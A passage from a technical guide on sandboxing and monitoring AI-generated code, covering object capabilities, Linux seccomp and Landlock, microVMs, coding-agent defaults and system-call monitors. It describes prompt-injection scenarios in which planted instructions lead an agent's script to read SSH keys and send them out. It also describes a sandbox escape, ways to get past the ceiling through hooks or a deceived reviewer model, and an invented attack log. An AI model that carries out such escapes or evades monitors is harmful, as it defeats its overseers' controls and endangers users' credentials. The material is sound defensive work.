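late = [order for order in orders.all() if order.days_late > 7]
print(len(late))
```

Trusted software creates `orders` and passes it to the generated program. The object has one method, `all`, which returns copies of this shop's orders, and the runtime provides no network function. Suppose a customer has hidden an instruction in the notes of an order, and the model follows it by adding a line to upload the whole list to an outside address. The line fails because there is no network function to call. The program also cannot delete an order, since `orders` has no method for that.

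An object used in this way is called an *object capability*, because holding it gives a program the right to use it. The idea descends from Saltzer and Schroeder's unforgeable ticket. *Why, and how you need to sandbox AI-Generated Code?* (Agrawal, 2026) compares the alternatives to giving a visitor a master key with a list of ten thousand forbidden rooms, or giving them the keys to three rooms.

The design works only if the program has no other way to get objects. Standard Python doesn't meet this condition, because any program can import the file and network libraries. The objects must also allow only a limited set of operations. If `orders` accepted any database command as text, the program could change data through it even though it is meant to be read-only. Data can also leak through the program's output, which goes back to the agent, and the agent may have a network connection even if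 the program does not.

Monty, from the software company Pydantic, is a Python interpreter built this way for code that models write. It runs a subset of Python, and Pydantic's *Security Model* explains that sandboxed code cannot access the host machine because the interpreter contains no operation for doing so. When a program calls a function supplied by the host, Monty pauses, the host runs the function, and the program continues with the result. According to Docs.rs' *monty 0.0.21*, a host can also give the program access to a folder, either read-only or with any changes kept in memory. Monty stops endless loops at a time limit, so it does not need to ban `while True`.

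Pydantic reports in *Monty* that getting a new sandbox takes 0.8 milliseconds, compared with 195 for a local Docker container. The real gap is narrower, because the Monty figure is for taking a ready-made worker from a pool, while the Docker figure is for starting a container from scratch. The difference is probably still large enough to matter for an agent that runs hundreds of tiny programs.

In May 2026 Pydantic invited the public to break into Monty, its interpreter written in Rust, and somebody extracted the secret in under 48 hours. Pydantic traced the escape to two faults in the interpreter. Its clean-up routine could release memory that a program was still using, and a small section of code that bypassed Rust's safety checks made it possible to exploit that mistake to run arbitrary code. The winning program used only objects it had been given, and exploited a flaw in how the interpreter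 handled an ordinary list operation. Users therefore have to trust the interpreter as well as the objects passed to the program.

Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results* reported in August that a second round, which started at the end of May, produced no escapes. An unclaimed bounty is only weak evidence of security, however. Monty now runs in a separate process, so a crash no longer brings down the agent's software. The documentation still labels the interpreter experimental, although Pydantic says several companies already use it in production.

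### Isolates and WebAssembly

An *isolate* is a separate environment inside a JavaScript engine, with its own memory and global variables. Agrawal, of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes a system that creates one for each small program an agent writes. The parent application passes in a logger and a database object that can query only the current user's data, and it switches off direct network access. When the generated code calls the database object, the request returns to trusted code, which decides which methods exist and which arguments are valid.

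The parent's passwords and API keys never enter the isolate. If a program needs an outside service, it calls a proxy that the developer controls, and the proxy adds the key. The proxy can also limit which addresses the program can reach and how often it can send requests, though the program can still send data out through the proxy if its rules are loose.

*WebAssembly* is a compact code format that began in web browsers. A WebAssembly program works in its own block of memory and can affect the outside world only through functions that the host supplies, so it suits the same approach. Developers can compile languages such as C and Rust into it, and even a whole Python interpreter. As with Monty, the protection depends largely on what the host supplies. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25905* (2026) describes a tool called MCP Run Python that ran Python on WebAssembly but gave it access to the surrounding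 JavaScript, so any Python program could alter the host's environment. The flaw was that the host had supplied too powerful a function, not that the WebAssembly format had failed.

One kind of sandbox can also run inside the other. In *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*, Willison (2026) ran Monty inside WebAssembly, so an attacker who broke the interpreter would still have to escape WebAssembly.

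Agrawal roughly estimates that an isolate starts in about a millisecond and a container in a few seconds. Isolates suit calculations, data conversion and short tools, but not the failing-test job from earlier sections, which needs a real file system, installed packages and the ability to start other programs. Agrawal would use a container for that job, and would let a single agent switch between isolates and containers as its work requires.

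### Type checkers that track access

When a program gets its access through objects handed to it, that access is usually controlled while the program runs. A type checker, which many languages use to reject mistakes such as adding a number to a date, can do part of this before the program starts. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses *capture checking*, an experimental feature of the programming language Scala 3, to track access in this way.

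Each type carries a *capture set*, an upper limit on the capabilities that a value of that type can use. For example, `String ->{f} Unit` is the type of a function that takes text, returns no useful value and may use the capability `f`, which might be permission to write one file. If the function also used the network, the compiler would reject the program. A function with an empty capture set is *pure*, meaning that it can calculate a result but cannot write a file or send a message. Capture sets apply much the same idea as the ceiling C to individual functions.

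TACIT, a system by Odersky and colleagues, wraps confidential data so that only pure functions can work on it, and the results stay wrapped. An agent can have a separate trusted model summarise a confidential report and then save the summary, without the text reaching the agent's own model. This gives some of the control over information flow that an ordinary ceiling lacks. It works only if code cannot bypass the type checker, so TACIT compiles everything in a *safe mode* that bans features for disguising a value's type or inspecting objects at run time.

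The researchers tested this on a project with a folder of secrets. They ran 131 trials on each of two models. Most were ordinary tasks with planted instructions, and the rest were direct or deceptive requests for the secrets. Without the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. With it, neither model leaked anything, as expected, because the types rule out exactly the kind of leak the attacks targeted. On AgentDojo, the more general set of planted instructions that Progent also used, TACIT blocked every attack but one.

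The models performed well in the unfamiliar language. On simulated customer-service tasks, they scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher when writing Scala than when making ordinary tool calls. On real software issues from GitHub, the one model tested solved 41.7% with Scala and 43.3% with tool calls. At most 8% of the customer-service programs needed another attempt after a compiler error.

Unlike STELP's line-by-line execution, checking types in advance stops a program with a forbidden capability before it starts. Some limits can still be checked only while the program runs. TACIT can establish in advance that a program uses only the file access it was given, but a path outside the permitted folder causes an error only when the program tries to access it.

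In *LACUNA* (2026), an agent fills a gap in an existing program, and the variables available at that point are its permissions. The agent's code may read a file there, but the compiler rejects code that returns a file reader for later use, because the access would outlive the block that granted it. This prevents one form of the lingering authority that Santos-Grueiro described. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) adds a way to group capabilities into classes and exclude a whole class at once. An organisation could presumably define a class for network access and exclude it from all generated code, which would also block kinds of connection added later.

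The guarantee relies on the compiler, about 1,000 lines of supporting code, and any library a programmer has manually marked as safe. It does not cover timing, so a program could still reveal a little about a secret by how long it takes to run. The largest gap is external commands. If the ceiling lets a program start `git` or a test runner, that command runs as a separate process that Scala's rules do not cover. Odersky and colleagues recommend permitting only a short list of commands and running them in an ordinary sandbox.

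## Enforcing the ceiling in the operating system

The operating system can restrict both generated code and the test runners, compilers and package installers it starts, which a limit built into one programming language cannot do. A trusted program called a *launcher* configures the kernel to refuse certain requests, then starts the generated code.

Linux has no single setting for this, so a launcher combines several mechanisms:

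| Mechanism | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| `no_new_privs` | Extra rights gained by starting a program | Rights the process already has |
| Dropped capabilities | Pieces of root's power | Everything an ordinary user may do |
| Namespaces | The view of other files, processes and networks | Whatever the launcher puts inside |
| seccomp | Whole kinds of system call | The choice of file within a permitted call |
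| Landlock | Files and network ports that no rule allows | The choice of server on a permitted port |

On macOS, one mechanism called Seatbelt does much of this work.

### Rights that come from starting a program

A process can gain rights by starting a program with a setuid mark, such as `sudo`. The `no_new_privs` flag, added in Linux 3.5, prevents this. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*, any process can set the flag on itself, every program it starts inherits the flag, and nothing can unset it. Once the flag is set, the kernel ignores setuid marks and similar marks that attach capabilities to program files. If the agent's script runs `sudo`, it starts with the developer's rights instead of root's, so it cannot run commands as root.

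The flag does not affect rights that a process already has or gains in some other way. A process running as root can still switch to another user, and a process can still receive an open file from another one. A kernel bug can still make an ordinary process root.

If the launcher runs as root, as container software often does, it should give up root's rights before the generated code starts. Linux divides these rights into capabilities, which the launcher can drop one at a time, and a test runner rarely needs any of them. A launcher started by an ordinary developer usually has no capabilities to drop.

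### Namespaces

A *namespace* gives a group of processes its own version of some part of the system. A script's mount namespace might contain the project and the system's libraries but no `~/.ssh` directory, so the script has no path to the SSH keys. A network namespace can be set up without a route to the outside world, and a process namespace hides the other programs running on the machine.

*Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex uses Bubblewrap, a small Linux program that launches other programs in a sandbox. Bubblewrap first makes the whole disk visible but read-only, then mounts the working directory again with permission to write. A generated script can therefore change the project and nothing else on the disk, but it can still read any file that the developer can.

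Setting up namespaces normally requires root privileges. Linux avoids this requirement with *user namespaces*, which give a process every capability inside the namespace but leave it an ordinary user outside. Any process can create one without special rights, unless an administrator has disabled the feature. The capabilities apply only to things that belong to the namespace, but they let the process call parts of the kernel that ordinary users cannot normally reach, and any of those parts may contain a bug. `no_new_privs` does not prevent this, because the process gains the capabilities without starting a program. A well-designed launcher uses a user namespace to build the sandbox and then stops the generated code from creating more of them.

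### seccomp filters

A *seccomp filter* is a small program that the kernel runs at each system call. It receives the number that identifies the call and the raw values of its arguments, and returns one of eight verdicts. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* lists them in order of priority:

| Verdict | Effect |
|---|---|
| Kill process | Ends the whole program without running the call |
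| Kill thread | Ends only the thread that made the call |
| Trap | Skips the call and sends the program a signal |
| Error | Skips the call and returns an error number |
| Notify | Pauses the caller and passes the call to a supervising program |
| Trace | Passes the call to a tracing program, which may change or skip it |
| Log | Records the call and runs it |
| Allow | Runs the call |

A process can have several filters, and the verdict nearest the top of the table applies. The agent's script can add its own filter, but an "allow" from that filter cannot override an "error" from the launcher's. Child processes inherit the filters.

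For most generated code, "error" is probably the best way to refuse a call. Harmless programs often try an optional feature and continue without it if the call fails, so killing them would stop jobs that could have finished. Killing makes more sense for calls that no test runner should make, such as loading kernel code. "Log" helps a developer find out which calls a program needs before writing the real filter.

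Filters are easy to get wrong. Some processors accept system calls under more than one numbering scheme, so a filter has to check which scheme the program is using as well as the call's number. Otherwise, it may confuse a forbidden call with a harmless one. The documentation also warns against letting sandboxed programs trace one another, because a tracing program can alter a call after the filter has approved it.

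Seccomp filters cannot follow pointers, which is their main limitation. When a program opens a file, it passes the kernel the memory address where the file's name is stored, and the filter receives only that address. The filter can refuse every attempt to open a file, but it cannot distinguish a test file from an SSH key. For this reason, the kernel documentation describes seccomp as a tool for building sandboxes, not as a sandbox. Its main benefit is that a program can reach less of the kernel's code, and so fewer of the kernel's bugs.

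### Landlock rules on files and ports

Landlock controls which files a process can access. Mickaël Salaün's documentation, *Landlock* (2026), describes it as a way for any process, including an unprivileged one, to restrict itself. The launcher chooses which access rights to control and lists the directories where the process may use each one. The kernel denies those rights everywhere else. For the failing-test job, the rules might allow reading files and running programs in `/usr`, and reading and writing files in the project directory and one temporary directory.

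Once the rules are in force, the process can add restrictions but never remove them, and its child processes inherit them. Each new set of rules adds a layer, up to 16, and an access succeeds only if every layer allows it. This works like the clamp P = proposed ∩ C from the formal model. If the first layer is the ceiling, later layers can narrow the active authority but cannot raise it above the ceiling. Landlock also refuses to move a file if the move would give the program more rights over it.

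Landlock has some gaps that matter for generated code:

- *Network rules name ports, not servers.* A rule that allows port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, allows a connection to any web server in the world.
- *The kernel checks a file when a program opens it.* Files that were open before the rules took effect stay usable, a small case of lingering authority.
- *Some operations have no rule.* Landlock cannot yet stop a program from changing a file's permissions or owner, or from looking up its size and date. A namespace that hides the file can.
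- *Older kernels support fewer rules.* Landlock could not restrict TCP ports before its fourth version, UDP ports before its tenth, or connections to local services through socket files before its ninth.

Many machines run services that accept requests through a special file, called a socket file, instead of the network. These files are easy to overlook, and blocking network ports does not block access to them. Docker's main service uses one and usually runs as root, so a script that can talk to it may be able to use it as a confused deputy to have work done with root's rights.

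The documentation recommends a best-effort approach to old kernels, in which a program applies whatever rules the kernel supports and skips the rest. This is sensible for a trusted program guarding against its own bugs, but awkward for a privilege ceiling, because the same settings could block the network on one machine and leave it open on another without warning the developer. A launcher for untrusted code should probably refuse to start if it cannot apply all the rules.

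The October 2026 edition of the documentation adds rules for capabilities and namespaces. A launcher can use them to stop a process from using a capability, however the process obtained it, including through a user namespace. The edition that Salaün published in June doesn't include these rules, so few machines are likely to have them yet.

### Seatbelt

Seatbelt is the sandbox built into macOS. A launcher gives it a text profile listing the permitted operations on files, the network and other system services. The kernel applies the profile to the program and everything it starts.

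Codex writes a new profile for each command based on the user's settings and passes it to Apple's `sandbox-exec` program. The result is much the same as on Linux, with a read-only disk, a writable project and no network. `sandbox-exec` still works, but Apple has long marked it as deprecated, which makes it risky for products to depend on.

### The order of the steps

A launcher that used all of the Linux mechanisms would apply them in roughly this order:

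1. *Start a child process and close any files it does not need.* Several of the restrictions are permanent, so the launcher applies them to a child and keeps its own rights. Landlock does not cover files that are already open, so any left open would stay outside the ceiling.
2. *Create the namespaces and arrange the file system.* This has to happen before Landlock, because a process with Landlock file rules can no longer mount anything.
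3. *Drop capabilities.* Mounting requires them, so they cannot go any earlier.
4. *Set `no_new_privs`.* Without the flag, the kernel does not let an unprivileged process apply Landlock rules or a seccomp filter.
5. *Apply the Landlock rules.*
6. *Install the seccomp filter.* The filter will usually forbid some of the calls that the earlier steps used, so it comes last.
7. *Start the generated program.*

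The requirement in step 4 protects setuid programs. Without it, a script could install a filter and then start a program that runs as root. The filter might make the kernel skip the program's request to give up root privileges but report success, so the program would keep running as root. `no_new_privs` prevents this because the program never becomes root.

Setting the flag too early can also cause trouble if the tool that creates the namespaces is a setuid program, because the tool will not get the rights it needs. According to the kernel documentation, the flag may also prevent some security modules from tightening their rules when a new program starts, as they normally do. OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation*, a set of unofficial notes on Codex's source code, confirms that Codex sets the flag before it installs its filter.

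Any step can fail, for instance on a kernel that lacks a required feature. If one does, the launcher should exit without starting the program, which would otherwise run with more access than the ceiling allows.

### The check-to-use race

Landlock and seccomp can enforce any rule the launcher can state in advance. They cannot enforce "connect only to the package server", because the destination is in the program's memory, which a filter cannot read. The "notify" verdict seems to solve this. The kernel pauses the caller and alerts a *supervisor*, a separate trusted process that can read the caller's memory, find the destination and decide whether to let the call continue.

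This creates a *check-to-use race*. The kernel pauses only the thread that made the call, so another thread in the same program, which shares its memory, can replace the approved address while the supervisor is deciding. When the call continues, the kernel reads the memory again and uses the new address. The Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)* states that supervisors must not use the feature to enforce security policy in this way. A supervisor should let a call continue only if something else, such as the kernel's own permission checks, would block it if the arguments changed.

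The feature was instead designed to let a supervisor carry out a call itself on behalf of a less privileged program. For example, a container manager might mount a disk for a container that isn't allowed to mount one. If the supervisor copies the arguments once, then checks and acts on that copy, later changes to the program's memory don't affect the call.

### Sandlock

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) is a sandbox for coding agents that divides enforcement this way. The kernel enforces every rule that can be fixed before the program starts, such as which directories are readable and which system calls are forbidden. The supervisor handles only decisions that depend on run-time values. If neither can enforce a rule safely, Sandlock refuses the operation. It needs no root access, container images or special set-up.

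When the agent's script tries to connect to a server that a rule identifies by name, the following happens:

1. The seccomp filter returns "notify", and the kernel pauses the call.
2. The supervisor copies the destination out of the script's memory, then confirms that the paused call still exists. The script could have exited in the meantime, and another process could have taken over its number.
3. The supervisor compares its copy with the list of permitted servers.
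4. If the destination is allowed, the supervisor takes a duplicate of the script's socket (its end of the connection) and connects it using the copied address.
5. The script receives the result as if it had made the connection itself. The original call never resumes.

A supervisor cannot start a program on a script's behalf, because the process that makes the call becomes the new program. Sandlock therefore freezes every thread and process that shares the script's memory before it reads the call's arguments, and keeps them frozen while the call goes ahead, so that they cannot change the arguments after the check. If it cannot freeze them, it refuses the call. Sandlock leaves path restrictions to Landlock, where this race does not arise.

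The supervisor can also tighten the limits while a job is running, for example by withdrawing network access when the test runner starts. Wang and Zheng caution that a program's name is only a hint, since hostile code can rename a tool or write its own version. A hijacked installation script could presumably keep its connection by running the tests under another name. It would be safer for the agent's software, which requests each step, to make the change itself.

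Sandlock looks up each permitted server's address once, at the start, so later changes to the internet's address records cannot redirect a connection. This rules out wildcards such as "any address under example.com". A local proxy can also apply rules to individual web requests, for example letting a script read GitHub issues but not delete a repository. For encrypted traffic, this works only if the script trusts a certificate that belongs to the sandbox. Otherwise, Sandlock can identify which server the script contacts but not what it requests.

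Sandlock can hold back a script's changes to files until somebody accepts or discards them, though it cannot undo anything sent over the network. It can also connect several sandboxes so that data flows from one to the next. One stage might read a private file without network access, and another might use the network without access to the file. This is a practical way to limit combinations of permissions, but it still depends on dividing the job sensibly, and Sandlock does not check what one stage passes to the next.

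### What the tests of Sandlock measured

Coding agents may run dozens of short commands a minute, so start-up time matters. Running a trivial command in Sandlock took about 6 milliseconds, roughly 5 more than running it with no sandbox. Wang and Zheng compare this with other methods:

| Method | Approximate start-up time |
|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms |
| Firejail or bubblewrap | 30 ms |
| Firecracker | 100 ms |
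| gVisor | 200 ms |
| Docker, without root | 300 ms |

By these figures, an agent that runs 40 commands a minute, each in a fresh sandbox, would wait about 12 seconds each minute with Docker and a quarter of a second with Sandlock. But the researchers benchmarked only Sandlock and Docker, and ran Docker in its usual form, with root. Docker took roughly 260 milliseconds, about 44 times as long as Sandlock. The other figures in the table are only rough guides.

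Once a program is running, the kernel's fixed rules barely slow it down. Redis, a popular database, handled 75,200 writes a second in Sandlock and 75,500 without it. Calls that go through the supervisor are slower. A small message and its reply took 55 microseconds instead of 20, which is still negligible compared with the time a language model takes to respond.

Wang and Zheng call their evaluation preliminary. The security part consists of only ten checks, such as trying to read a file outside the permitted directories or connect to an unlisted server. Sandlock passed all ten, which confirms that the rules work as written, but nobody in the study tried to break out of the sandbox. All the measurements come from one computer. Python, Node, `make` and `pytest` ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary directories, but the researchers have not tested a wide range of tools.

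Sandlock also requires Linux 6.12 or later and does not fall back to weaker rules on older versions. Its memory limits are better at catching accidents than attacks, because the supervisor counts the memory a program requests and can miss some kinds of growth. Above all, Wang and Zheng assume that the kernel has no exploitable flaws. For a service that runs hostile code from many customers on the same machine, they recommend a microVM.

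### gVisor and microVMs

Landlock, seccomp and ordinary containers all rely on the host's kernel, which is large and regularly turns out to have bugs. Putting another kernel between the generated code and the host gives a stronger boundary. This is a reasonable precaution even without an outside attacker, because researchers have measured how well capable models can escape from weak containers.

*gVisor*, from Google, is a kernel that runs as an ordinary program. It receives system calls from the code inside it and handles most of them itself, making a much narrower set of requests to the host. A *microVM* is a virtual machine without most of the usual virtual hardware, so it starts quickly. It runs a complete guest kernel, and the processor helps separate it from the host. Firecracker, which Amazon developed for its cloud services, is the best-known software for running microVMs.

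| Boundary | What has to be free of serious flaws | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox or container | The parts of the host kernel that the code can call | Little extra work per call, though containers start slowly |
| gVisor | gVisor, and the narrow part of the host kernel behind it | Slower system calls, and some programs that do not work |
| MicroVM | The virtual machine software, the host's support for it, and the processor | Hardware support, disk images and memory for a second kernel |

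Code that exploits a bug in a microVM's guest kernel still needs a second flaw to reach the host, unless the launcher shares too much with the guest, as happened with the shared disk in Claude Cowork. Having a separate guest kernel also does not limit what the code may do with files and credentials inside the virtual machine.

A sandbox's start-up time is a poor guide to how well it isolates code. In Wang and Zheng's table, Docker is the slowest method to start but shares the host's kernel, while Firecracker starts in a third of the time and doesn't share it. An agent can also avoid most of the delay by starting one virtual machine per session and running each command in a light process sandbox inside it. The sandbox separates the installation step from the tests, and the virtual machine protects the developer's computer if the guest kernel fails.

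NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel for coding agents, but its mandatory controls only limit network access, writes outside the project and changes to the agent's configuration. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* likewise advises developers to run agents' code in isolated machines such as virtual machines, with separate ones for users who must not share data. A process sandbox may be enough for a developer working alone on trusted code, but the case for a virtual machine gets stronger as the agent reads more material from strangers.

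### What Codex restricts by default

Codex has four sandbox modes, which Vaughan sets out in an earlier post, *Inside the Codex Sandbox*:

| Mode | Files | Network |
|---|---|---|
| `read-only` | No writing | Off |
| `workspace-write` | Writing only in the working directory and listed folders | Off unless the user enables it |
| `external-sandbox` | No limits from Codex | Left to an outer container |
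| `danger-full-access` | No limits | No limits |

OpenAI makes `workspace-write` the default on the user's own machine, so developers get a sandbox without changing any settings. The default matters because few people would turn on a sandbox themselves. The `external-sandbox` mode is for build servers that already run Codex in a container or virtual machine. If somebody chooses it on a machine that has neither, nothing enforces a ceiling.

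Codex's sandboxing mechanism depends on the operating system. It uses Seatbelt on macOS, and on Windows it runs commands under a separate account with restricted rights. In *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, Willison (2025) found that it combined Landlock with seccomp on Linux. By May 2026, Vaughan described it as using bubblewrap as well, and according to OpenOxide's notes, Landlock is a fallback for machines where bubblewrap is unavailable. The fallback applies Landlock on the best-effort basis that the kernel documentation recommends, so its protection may vary with the age of the kernel.

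The default protects the developer's files much better against changes than against reading. Since the whole disk is readable, a hijacked script can open the developer's SSH keys. It cannot send them out while the network is off, but it can print them into the agent's context, and a later step with network access could leak them. NVIDIA recommends blocking reads outside the project, although it does not list this as mandatory either.

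Whether the sandbox is a true ceiling depends on a second setting, which controls what happens when a command needs more access. OpenAI explains that under the `on-request` policy, Codex works inside the sandbox and asks before going beyond it. By default it asks the user, but the user can have a reviewing agent answer eligible requests instead. The sandbox then sets the current level of access, and the ceiling is whatever the reviewer might approve. If the reviewer is a language model, a planted instruction that deceives it can raise the limit. Under the `never` policy, Codex does not ask, so a command that exceeds `workspace-write` should fail. This is much closer to a fixed ceiling, but it interrupts more jobs.

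The cloud version of Codex instead runs each task in a container on OpenAI's servers, which keeps the code away from the user's computer. A set-up script runs first and can use the network and any secrets the user has configured, for example to install packages from a private server. Codex then removes the secrets, and the agent starts work with the network off by default. If the agent follows a planted instruction, it therefore cannot obtain those secrets unless a copy was left in a file during set-up. A malicious package could still read them during set-up, so the dependencies installed then need to be trustworthy.

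Anthropic's Claude Code takes a similar approach on the user's machine. The sandbox Anthropic added in October 2025 used Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, and sent network traffic through a proxy that allowed only approved sites. Users had to switch it on. It covered shell commands and the programs those commands started, while the agent's own file-editing tools followed separate permission rules.

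### What runs outside the sandbox

A product's sandbox usually covers the commands that the model asks to run, but an agent also depends on software that starts in other ways. *Hooks* are commands that run automatically on events such as the user submitting a request. Many agents use tool servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. NVIDIA notes that hooks and the commands that start local tool servers often run outside the sandbox, with all of the developer's rights.

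Software that runs outside the sandbox, such as a hook, can let generated code get past the ceiling even if the kernel enforces it perfectly. If the project contains a hook's configuration file and the agent is allowed to write anywhere in the project, a sandboxed script can change what the hook will run later. NVIDIA recommends blocking the agent's access to such files and sandboxing the entire development environment along with every hook and tool it starts.

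Tool servers need separate limits because their actions may take place on another machine. Turning off the network for shell commands does not stop an agent from asking a connected service to send an email. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can ask for approval when a tool is labelled as having side effects, and always asks when it is labelled destructive. This works when tools are labelled accurately, but a malicious or careless developer could leave the label out.

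## Detecting elevated operations and unauthorised system calls

If the agent's script tries to open an SSH key and the kernel blocks it, the key is safe, but nobody learns about the attempt unless something records it. The agent may still finish the repair and report success. A sandbox can therefore be good at blocking forbidden operations but bad at detecting attempts to perform them.

Blocked attempts are worth recording mainly because they can alert a reviewer to read the rest of the session's edits closely. A script that tried to read the SSH keys may have followed a planted instruction, and the same instruction may have shaped edits that the ceiling allowed. Blocked attempts also reveal mistakes in the ceiling, such as a missing permission for a local database that the tests need.

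Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentSpy* that when a sandbox blocks an action, the steps that depend on it never run, so the log may show only the start of an attack. Their monitoring system, also called AgentSpy, lets the agent finish its work inside a microVM and checks the record afterwards. This suits a company deciding whether to adopt a *skill*, a package of instructions and scripts for agents, because the virtual machine need not contain any real secrets. On a developer's own computer, it makes more sense to block first and record the refusal.

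### Signals worth watching

A monitor has to look for two kinds of system call. Elevated operations, such as mounting a disk or loading kernel code, can be recognised by their type because few programs need them. Other unauthorised calls are ordinary operations, such as opening a file, that exceed the ceiling only because of their target. The table groups the main signals and lists legitimate programs that also produce them.

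| Signal | Typical system calls | Honest programs that do this |
|---|---|---|
| Change of user identity | `setuid`, `setgid` | Installers, and servers that start as root and then give it up |
| Change of ownership, permissions or capabilities | `chown`, `chmod`, `capset` | Almost any build, which uses `chmod` to make files executable |
| Mounts and new namespaces | `mount`, `unshare`, `setns` | Container builders, web browsers and some build systems |
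| Access to another process | `ptrace`, `process_vm_readv` | Debuggers and some memory-leak checkers |
| Loading kernel code | `init_module`, `finit_module`, `bpf` | Driver installers and performance profilers |
| Unexpected program | `execve` | Set-up scripts that compile a small program in a temporary directory and run it |
| Unexpected connection | `connect` | Package installers, and tests that start a local server |

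Loading a kernel module is the clearest sign of unauthorised activity, because hardly any test suite does it. A call to `chmod` means very little by itself. How suspicious most other operations are depends on the agent's task. Creating a new namespace, for example, is routine when the agent is building a container but odd when it is fixing a function that compares dates.

AgentSpy's rules flag similar behaviour in four classes: reading credentials, changing files outside the agent's workspace, gaining privileges or running programs from untrusted places, and contacting unlisted servers. Each rule tests a single system call, so an alert can identify the rule, the program and the file involved. If a task needs something the rules would flag, such as a package server, someone adds it to that task's list of exceptions.

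### Where a monitor can watch

The agent's own log is the easiest record to obtain, but it leaves out most of what a script does. In an example from Bühler and colleagues, a tampered skill tells the agent to run a script before reporting its results. The agent's log contains one command, which finished normally. The system-call record shows that the script started another program, which opened a private SSH key and then connected to an outside server.

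Linux offers several places to collect a fuller record:

| Observation point | What it can record | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| seccomp logging | Which call a program made | The file name or network address |
| Audit system | Selected calls, with file names, users and results | Events lost when the machine is busy |
| ptrace | Every call, with its arguments | Few, but it slows the program and needs protection from it |
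| eBPF monitor | Whichever kernel events its author chose | Whatever the author left out, such as refused calls |
| gVisor | The calls that gVisor handles | Anything that runs outside gVisor |

Seccomp logging is most useful for detecting system calls that no legitimate script should make. By default, the kernel doesn't log calls that a filter blocks by returning an error, so the launcher has to enable logging when it installs the filter.

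The *audit system* is the traditional choice. An administrator writes rules, and a background service called auditd records the system calls that match them, whether they succeeded or failed. This can produce a lot of data. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that traced much of the overhead to moving records out of the kernel. Bühler and colleagues reduced the volume by skipping frequent calls that act on open files, since the log had recorded each file when the program opened it.

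*ptrace* lets one process pause another at each system call and inspect it. Debuggers use it, as does strace, a common tool that lists a program's system calls. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, ran strace inside each agent's container and collected about 3,500 events per session. The pauses slow the program down, and a process can have only one tracer, so a debugger will not work in a traced job. King and colleagues also had to give the container permission to trace its own processes. They acknowledge that a malicious agent could in principle use this permission to interfere with strace. The log would record the attempt, but none of their detectors looked for it.

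*eBPF* monitors are small programs that run inside the kernel. Before loading one, the kernel checks, for example, that it will finish and access only valid memory. An administrator can attach these monitors to a wide range of events without restarting the machine. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) lists this as one advantage over auditd. Falco, a widely used open-source monitor, can collect its events through eBPF. Loading an eBPF program normally requires elevated rights, which generated code should never have.

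Agent-Warden is an eBPF monitor that tracks influence between programs and files. If a generated script writes a file and an unrelated program reads it an hour later, the monitor links the two. Cui and colleagues measured a slowdown of 0.2% to 3.5% in their tests. To avoid false links, the monitor records only operations that succeeded, so a refused attempt to read an SSH key would not appear in its record. Anyone who wants to know about blocked attempts needs another source of data.

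gVisor can log the system calls it handles for a script, but a monitor on the host picks up mainly gVisor's own calls. Virtual machines also limit what a host monitor can detect, because the guest kernel handles the script's calls. AgentSpy runs its monitors inside the microVM, where they can observe every system call the agent's programs make, but code that gained root there could presumably switch them off.

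### An invented log

Suppose the agent writes a script, `fix.py`, to repair the failing test. The ceiling allows access to the project, one temporary directory and the test runner, but not to the network or root. The table is an invented extract from the record of one run.

| | Program | Call | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `python3` | Start `pytest` | Allowed | Expected |
| 2 | `pytest` | Read `tests/test_dates.py` | Allowed | Expected |
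| 3 | `git` | Read `/home/dev/.gitconfig` | Refused | Harmless, because Git looks for its settings when it starts |
| 4 | `python3` | Make `/tmp/job/helper` executable | Allowed | Common in builds, but worth remembering |
| 5 | `python3` | Start `/tmp/job/helper` | Allowed | Unclear until the program does something |
| 6 | `pytest` | Connect to port 5432 on the same machine | Refused | Probably a test that needs a database, so the ceiling may be too low |
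| 7 | `helper` | Read `/home/dev/.ssh/id_ed25519` | Refused | Alert, since no date test needs a private key |
| 8 | `helper` | Connect to 203.0.113.8, port 443 | Refused | Alert, since the server is unknown and the attempt follows line 7 |
| 9 | `helper` | Change user identity to root | Refused | Alert, for an elevated operation that the task does not need |
| 10 | `python3` | Write `src/keys.py` | Allowed | Within the ceiling, but a person should read the change |

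Five of the ten calls failed, and two of those failures were probably benign, so alerting on every refusal would raise too many false alarms. Ignoring calls the kernel allowed would miss lines 4 and 5, which show where the hostile program came from, and line 10, which might be the signing-key attack.

The program names are only hints, so the file in line 7 is a much better basis for a rule. A more cautious attacker might also have given up after line 7, in which case lines 8 and 9 would never have appeared.

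Line 10 of the log shows which program changed the file and when, but not whether the change was authorised, because the same line would appear if the developer had asked for a new key.

### Learning what normal looks like

Writing a rule for every kind of bad behaviour is slow, so researchers have long tried to record normal behaviour and flag departures from it. Stephanie Forrest and colleagues proposed this for system calls in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996). They observed that a Unix program, such as one that delivers mail, normally makes its calls in a limited number of short patterns. An attack that makes the program do something new tends to produce new patterns.

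A later method from the same research, *STIDE*, works roughly as follows:

1. Run the program many times in clean conditions and record its system calls in order.
2. Slide a window of, say, six calls along each record, and store every sequence of six that appears.
3. During later runs, look up each new sequence of six in the store.
4. Raise an alarm if sequences appear that are not in it.

The method ignores file names and other arguments. It suits a mail program, which does much the same thing every day, better than a coding agent, which can write a different program for every request.

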